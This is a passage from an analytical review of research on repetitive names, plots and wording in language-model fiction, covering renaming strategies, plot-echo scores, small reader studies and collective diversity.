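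Skobelev and colleagues did not test names or stories, so their method's effect on the quality of fiction is unknown. A model that imitates a random sample of human stories might also imitate their average quality. Another risk is unfinished stories, which appeared after the first stage of DivLM. The order of training also matters, because later preference tuning can narrow the range of names again.

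### What developers have disclosed

Most of Lanchantin's co-authors work at Meta, and most of Springer's work at Apple, but that doesn't establish that either company uses these methods in its products. The models in these training experiments also have at most 9 billion parameters, except in the work on FTPO.

OpenAI's documented changes to its rewards and training examples concerned goblins, not characters' names. Claude now uses the name Elena Vasquez less often, but the cause is unknown.

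## Do more varied names make more varied stories?

Half of the 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected contain a lighthouse, and renaming every Elias would not change that. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever used the three default names, yet it gave more than half of its stories the same title. Default names may therefore be only the most visible part of a wider repetition that new names would not remove.

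### Repeated plot turns

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) looked for repetition in plots. One of their examples is Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", in which a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations from the man's question, none similar to Kafka's. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery. Any one of these continuations would seem reasonable to someone who hadn't read the others.

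The main experiment used 50 stories from Reddit and 50 summaries of television episodes, along with versions that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B wrote from the same prompts or opening sentences. Xu and colleagues cut every story into segments of 30 or 50 words. From each point in a story, a model wrote 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then judged whether each continuation contained a plot segment similar to the original one, with an instruction to disregard details such as characters' names. If p(i, j) is the share of continuations from the first *j* segments that echo segment *i*, the score for that segment is

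SG(i) = −Σ 0.9^j log p(i, j) / Σ 0.9^j

where the sums run over all the earlier points in the story. A high score means that the segment is unusual, and an echo lowers the score more if the model had seen less of the story. A segment that one in 20 continuations echoes at every point scores 3.0. A segment with no echoes scores 13.8, apparently because the calculation replaces zero with one in a million. The average therefore depends heavily on how many segments have no echo at all.

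Human stories scored significantly higher than the models' stories, and their lead over Llama 3 was more than 6 points. Plots also overlapped between models from different companies. When GPT-4 instead of Llama wrote the continuations for a sample of Llama's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit stories, so GPT-4's continuations overlapped with Llama's plots almost as much as Llama's own did.

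Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite this work for a gap in plot diversity of "7 to 9 times", but that figure comes from a measure Xu and colleagues use to study pacing. It is a difference of 7 to 9 percentage points in how sharply the score drops after a surprising moment.

Their comparison also has a gap, because they checked the human stories against continuations by models but not against other human stories. A plot turn that many people use but models avoid would therefore count as unique. Thennal D K and Hatzel compared human stories with each other, using 44 Reddit prompts and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. For each reference story, a program decided which of two other stories for the same prompt had the more similar narrative. It compared abstract themes, actions and outcomes, so the names should have had little influence.

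For most of the larger models, a second story by the same model won 80% to 90% of these comparisons. When the reference was a human story, another human story beat a model's story only 30.8% of the time, so a human story usually had more in common with a model's story than with one by another person. That would happen if the models write something close to an average story, because most stories are closer to the average than to another story chosen at random.

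The experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that default names are not the cause. When OLMo finished stories that people had started, the continuations became more uniform even though the human writers had already named most of the main characters.

### Changing only the names

Speculative naming was the most effective prompt-based remedy that Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested, but it can't change the plot because it adds names only after the story is finished. The wording hardly changes either. The share of distinct two-word sequences stayed within 0.008 of its value for ordinary stories under every strategy they tested.

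Mozo Quesada and colleagues also used embeddings to measure how similar the stories were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The moderate setting of speculative naming reduced the average similarity by 0.013. They don't count this as evidence of more varied plots, because the embeddings are based on the full text, including the names.

The five items that each story had to include made a larger difference. The average similarity was 0.271 with the items and 0.312 without them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that stories without the items converge "regardless of naming", but their evidence is weak. The only naming strategy they tried without the items was the request to avoid clichéd names, which left the similarity at 0.309. That request doesn't make names more varied, so the result can't show what more varied names would do.

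Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted how often sentences began with the same four words and found that instructions about names or clichés usually left this repetition unchanged or increased it. In one case, asking the model to avoid clichés raised the share of the most common opening from 32.5% to 53.8%.

Varied subjects don't guarantee varied wording either. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 models write 1.1 million poems on 248 subjects in 15 forms. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of the rhymes, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published poems. Matthews and Hamilton measured only words, opening phrases and rhymes, not whether the poems repeated ideas.

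A name could still affect the plot if the model received it before writing. Given a keeper called Tomasz, the model might choose a different coast and family history. None of these experiments tested this. Researchers could do so by removing the names from three sets of stories and comparing the plots: ordinary stories, the same stories with new names substituted afterwards, and new stories written from prompts that supply the names. If only the third set had more varied plots, that would suggest that supplying names before the model writes makes its plots more varied.

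### Three readers and 44 pairs

Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked three readers, the first author and two students from outside the project, to compare pairs of stories without knowing which strategy had produced them. Of the 44 pairs, 36 compared the strict setting of speculative naming, the reviewing agent and ordinary prompting with each other, and eight tested other details. For each pair, the readers chose the more creative story, the one they would rather read and the one with more natural names.

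These are the majority choices that the researchers report, without ties:

| Comparison | Question | Preferred | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict setting and ordinary prompt | More natural names | Strict setting, 6 of 8 | 0.29 |
| Strict setting and reviewing agent | More natural names | Neither, 4 of 8 each | 1 |
| Strict setting and ordinary prompt | More creative | Ordinary prompt, 7 of 10 | 0.34 |
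| Reviewing agent and ordinary prompt | Would rather read | Reviewing agent, 8 of 9 | 0.039 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this one-sided if readers had no real preference. Only the last result, the preference for the reviewing agent, is below the usual threshold of 0.05. It could easily be a false positive, because there were nine combinations of strategies and questions, and with nine independent tests the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 37%.

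The lack of a significant preference for the new names means just as little. With eight decided pairs, a result is significant only if all eight go the same way. If readers really preferred the new names 75% of the time, all eight pairs would favor them in only about one test in ten. Six of the eight favored the new names, which is compatible with a true preference of 35% to 97%.

The readers compared only two stories at a time, so they could judge whether a name like Kaelen sounded natural, but not whether they would tire of seeing it in story after story. Reducing that repetition is the main benefit of varied names, and a larger test of the same kind would still not measure it. A better test would give each reader ten stories produced with one strategy and ten with another, and ask which set felt more repetitive.

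Full names may also make the new stories worse in a way readers notice. Speculative naming produces many surnames, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that the stories then repeat the full name at nearly every mention. A human author would usually write "Kaelen Voss" once, then "Kaelen" or "he".

### How much variety is enough?

A default name for the hero makes little difference to someone who reads a single story. Repetition can matter within one story if two characters share a first name, which happened in 4.3% of the ordinary stories with at least two named characters and in about 0.2% of those from the strict setting. Default names matter more to someone who reads many stories. If ten stories are drawn at random from Hamilton and Mimno's collection, there is about a 79% chance that at least two include a character named Elias.

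Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave an early description of this conflict between single stories and collections. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories and let some of them request ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which included a story's prospects of publication, by 9.0%, and the least creative writers gained the most.

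But the stories by people with access to the ideas were more alike. With one idea, a story's similarity to the average of the others rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale. That is small in absolute terms, but it equals 10.7% of the range among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from the ideas but the collection becomes less varied.

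How much variety people want also depends on the task. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue that a mathematics problem should get the same answer every time, while stories should differ in elements such as plot, genre and setting, not just in vocabulary. By that standard, two stories with the same plot and different names are still nearly the same. In a small study with 22 participants, agreement on whether two answers were meaningfully different was 74% for creative writing and at least 85% for the other tasks.

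A conventional answer is arguably a reasonable response to a request with no detail. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about metaphors. They asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. People have used that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may be reflecting what people write. Testing this would require human answers to the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

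Schaeffer and colleagues also show that a common similarity measure can exaggerate convergence. An earlier paper, *Artificial Hivemind*, treated a similarity above 0.8 between two answers as a sign of convergence. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas exceed this threshold, because answers to the same prompt share a subject and a form. But the earlier paper's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the convergence was real.

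*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) compared 51,240 stories by models from five companies on 213 features of plot, character and narration. Stories by different models were about 40% closer when they shared a prompt than when their prompts were only similar. The same caution applies here, because two people given the same prompt would also write more similar stories, and the study did not include human writers.

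Convention is a weaker defence for names than for rivers. Elara is a rare name in real life and in human fiction, so a model that uses it constantly isn't following a human habit. The argument also doesn't justify thousands of stories about a keeper named Elias. When a request gives no detail, Elias is an acceptable name in any one of those stories, but Walter would be just as acceptable.

If models from different companies repeat the same elements, switching chatbots doesn't help much. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that chatbots can match or exceed people on individual creative tasks but give answers very similar to each other's. The problem may be growing. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) examined three years of model releases and found a significant fall in the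 diversity of answers to open-ended requests. Names are a partial exception, since a writer who switches from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to GPT-5.4-Mini will mostly get Mara instead of Elias, but the lighthouse is more likely to stay.

Complete variety would be a poor target, because a realistic town has more than one John. Mozo Quesada and colleagues propose setting the limit at a rate measured in human writing, but they don't have that measurement yet. Their strict setting has a collision probability of 0.010 for first names. The value for the film credits is somewhere below 0.027, so the strict setting could be above or below the human level. A large collection of novels would give a better estimate, ideally with separate figures for each genre and period.
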